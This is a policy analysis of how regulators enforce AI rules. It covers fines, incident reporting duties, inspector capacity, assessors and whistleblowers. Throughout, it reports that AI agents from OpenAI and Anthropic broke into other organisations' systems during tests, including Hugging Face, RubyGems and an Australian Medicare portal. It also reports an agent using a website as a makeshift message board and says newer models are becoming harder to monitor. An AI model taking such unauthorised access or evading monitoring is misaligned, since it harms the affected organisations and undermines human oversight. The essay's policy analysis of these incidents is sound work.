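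Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the European Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing the weights. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the questions to Euractiv but did not name the companies.

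The European Commission required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. These developers had not published the mandatory summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and can then fine the company for failing to reply.

The Commission sharpened its tone in September after more news of misbehaving agents. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

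In October Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had volunteered documents, which the Office judged insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

More details emerged in November. Uuk reports that the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear from press accounts whether these questions were a second round or part of the October requests.

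On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would confirm only that it was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers took effect, it had publicly done no more than question the two companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during that time, although four months is not slow for an EU investigation.

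### What a violation costs

The maximum EU fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The alternative limit of €15 million matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of an offence, so most fines should be well below the maximum.

How well a fine deters companies depends on the chance of detection. Suppose a company can save €100 million by hiding a risk. If the Commission discovers one such case in ten and always imposes the full €600 million, the expected fine is €60 million, so the company profits from hiding the risk. If the Commission discovers one in five, the expected fine rises to €120 million, which is more than the company saves. Hiring more inspectors can therefore have the same effect as raising fines.

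California's penalties are harder to calculate. AB 2013, the state's law on training data, sets none of its own. If the attorney general relied on the state's Unfair Competition Law, a court could impose up to $2,500 per violation. But that law does not define a violation, so it is unclear how many a developer with 2 million Californian users would commit by publishing nothing on any of the twelve required topics for a year.

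| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The missing summary | 1 | $2,500 |
| Each missing topic | 12 | $30,000 |
| Each day without a summary | 365 | $912,500 |
| Each user | 2 million | $5 billion |

California's courts decide case by case what counts as one violation, sometimes counting victims and sometimes misleading messages. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication. Violations are harder to count when a developer fails to publish a summary, because nobody received it and few users would have looked for it. Judges also have to consider how serious and persistent the conduct was, so a penalty of $5 billion is very unlikely. A legislature could settle how to count violations by setting a penalty per model per day.

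SB 53, California's safety law, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so it would probably worry more about the publicity than the money. The EU sets its limit as a percentage of revenue, so the maximum fine grows with the company and the definition of a violation matters much less.

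### Reporting the Hugging Face breach

A regulator can inspect developers only now and then, so it also relies on them to report what goes wrong. Two breaches by OpenAI's agents in 2026 exposed weaknesses in the existing reporting duties.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked its systems. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office.

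Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers in the upper tier to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a reporting template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

The breach may not have counted as a serious incident under the Act. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at a software company fits this list only loosely. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches, and signatories have five days to report one after learning that their model was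 involved.

A further difficulty is that Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption spares laboratories paperwork for experiments that affect nobody else, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably fell outside the reporting duty because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, believes OpenAI did have to report it but warns that the duty may not cover future incidents.

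*After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, which Küsters' account leaves out. OpenAI therefore had reporting duties for that model, though a lawyer could still argue that the test was exempt. If only the unreleased model had been involved, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, even though the harm to Hugging Face would have been the same.

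Stanciuc reports that the Commission could also act by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55(1)(b) supports this approach because it requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Legal experts doubt that the Act reaches that far, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same question.

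Küsters wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code or in guidance, how developers should report incidents that occur in tests before release. However, guidance cannot override an exemption in the Act, so a binding duty may require an amendment. The amendment could require developers to report whenever their models access someone else's systems without authorisation, whether or not the model is on sale. There is a precedent in aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

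Even a company with a duty to report serious incidents can interpret "serious" narrowly. In September independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI had sent the AI Office no formal report about this, and had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

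Regulators can estimate how many incidents developers fail to report by comparing separate lists. Suppose a developer reports 12 incidents in a year, victims and outside researchers report 10, and 4 incidents appear on both lists. The developer has then reported 40 per cent of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported the same share of all incidents, the total would be about 30 (12 ÷ 0.4). The true figure is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

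### Reporting the Medicare breach

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes documents, tabled in parliament in November, which show that news of the breach spread slowly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
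| 19 June | The agent accessed the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
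| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public | 97 |

Albanese said the breach happened on 18 July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Documents later showed that OpenAI's delay in giving notice was a month longer than that date implied. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had sent its notice to a generic address. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information.

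A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review of billions of agent runs, and a deadline that starts on discovery would not have changed that. It then took at least another 29 days to email the Australian government. Under a five-day limit like the one in the EU Code, the notice would have arrived by 17 August at the latest. The last nine days were lost inside the government, partly because the email went to an inbox for public tips. A reporting law therefore needs to name an office that receives reports around the clock, and to require developers to monitor their agents closely enough to detect breaches quickly.

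No existing reporting duty clearly covered this breach. Australian businesses and federal agencies must report data breaches likely to cause serious harm to individuals, according to *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*, from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, but this breach exposed only statistics and technical files. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but its definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

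The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November. The review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It also called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a company answerable for harm it did not intend. The government has not published the findings behind these recommendations. It plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), with legislation expected in 2027.

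### Finding enough inspectors

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If a thorough evaluation took six people three months, the whole unit, working on nothing else, could complete 24 a year. That might be enough to evaluate each of the largest models once, but developers update their models several times a year, and someone must also read the safety reports, incident reports and replies to information requests.

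Licensed private assessors could do some of this work. They could hire specialists at market salaries and expand faster than a public body. But an assessor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please the developer, because it may otherwise lose the next contract.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different system, in which auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Assessing AI requires more judgement than measuring smoke, but a regulator could copy all three changes. A 1 per cent levy on a training run that costs $50 million would provide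 $500,000 to assess the model.

Repeat checks can work even if they are rare. If the regulator repeats one assessment in twenty at random, and an assessor has falsified ten reports, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 per cent. An assessor that stands to lose its licence should take that risk seriously. Finding independent assessors is harder, because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. The regulator can ban assessors from owning shares in the companies they examine and impose a waiting period on former employees, but a long waiting period would leave it with hardly anyone to license.

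Whistleblowers cost much less and can point inspectors to the right records. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models. Since August, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and suppliers' staff, from retaliation. But many of the people who know most about the leading models work in California, where SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who builds web crawlers and sees the company ignoring opt-outs has to rely on more general employment law.

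A tip is useful mainly because it helps the Office decide what to request. A developer may answer a demand for "all safety tests" with thousands of files, but will find it hard to evade a demand for the test that a particular team ran on 3 May. The tip itself is not proof, since the person who gave it may be mistaken or have a grudge.

Governments could also share the testing. The British and American AI institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2024. If ten countries each need to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, one good evaluation could serve them all, and the developer would have to protect its weights during one inspection instead of ten. But each country's confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on, and a government that hopes to use a model for its own defence may not want others to know what the model can do.

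Shared testing works best for questions with the same answer everywhere, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. It would not help the Commission decide whether a developer had respected European opt-outs. The Commission would also need to see the test questions and raw results before relying on a foreign evaluation, because a company facing a €600 million fine would challenge that evaluation in court.
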